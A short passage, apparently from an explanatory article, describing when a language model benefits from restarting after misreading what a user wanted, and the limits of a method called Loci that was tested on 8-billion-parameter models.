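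When the model started again in twenty questions, it had to ask for everything a second time and could make new mistakes. Starting again took much less work for bookings, where the model could recover each requirement with a direct question. It takes even less for a neutral factual question, which already contains everything the model needs.

Loci's results come from models with 8 billion parameters and concern errors about what the user wanted. The method needs a complete list of possible answers and a user who can say which inferences are right. A question such as whether to build nuclear power stations has no such list, and the person asking can't say which inferences are right, so claims about it have to be confirmed with the outside source.
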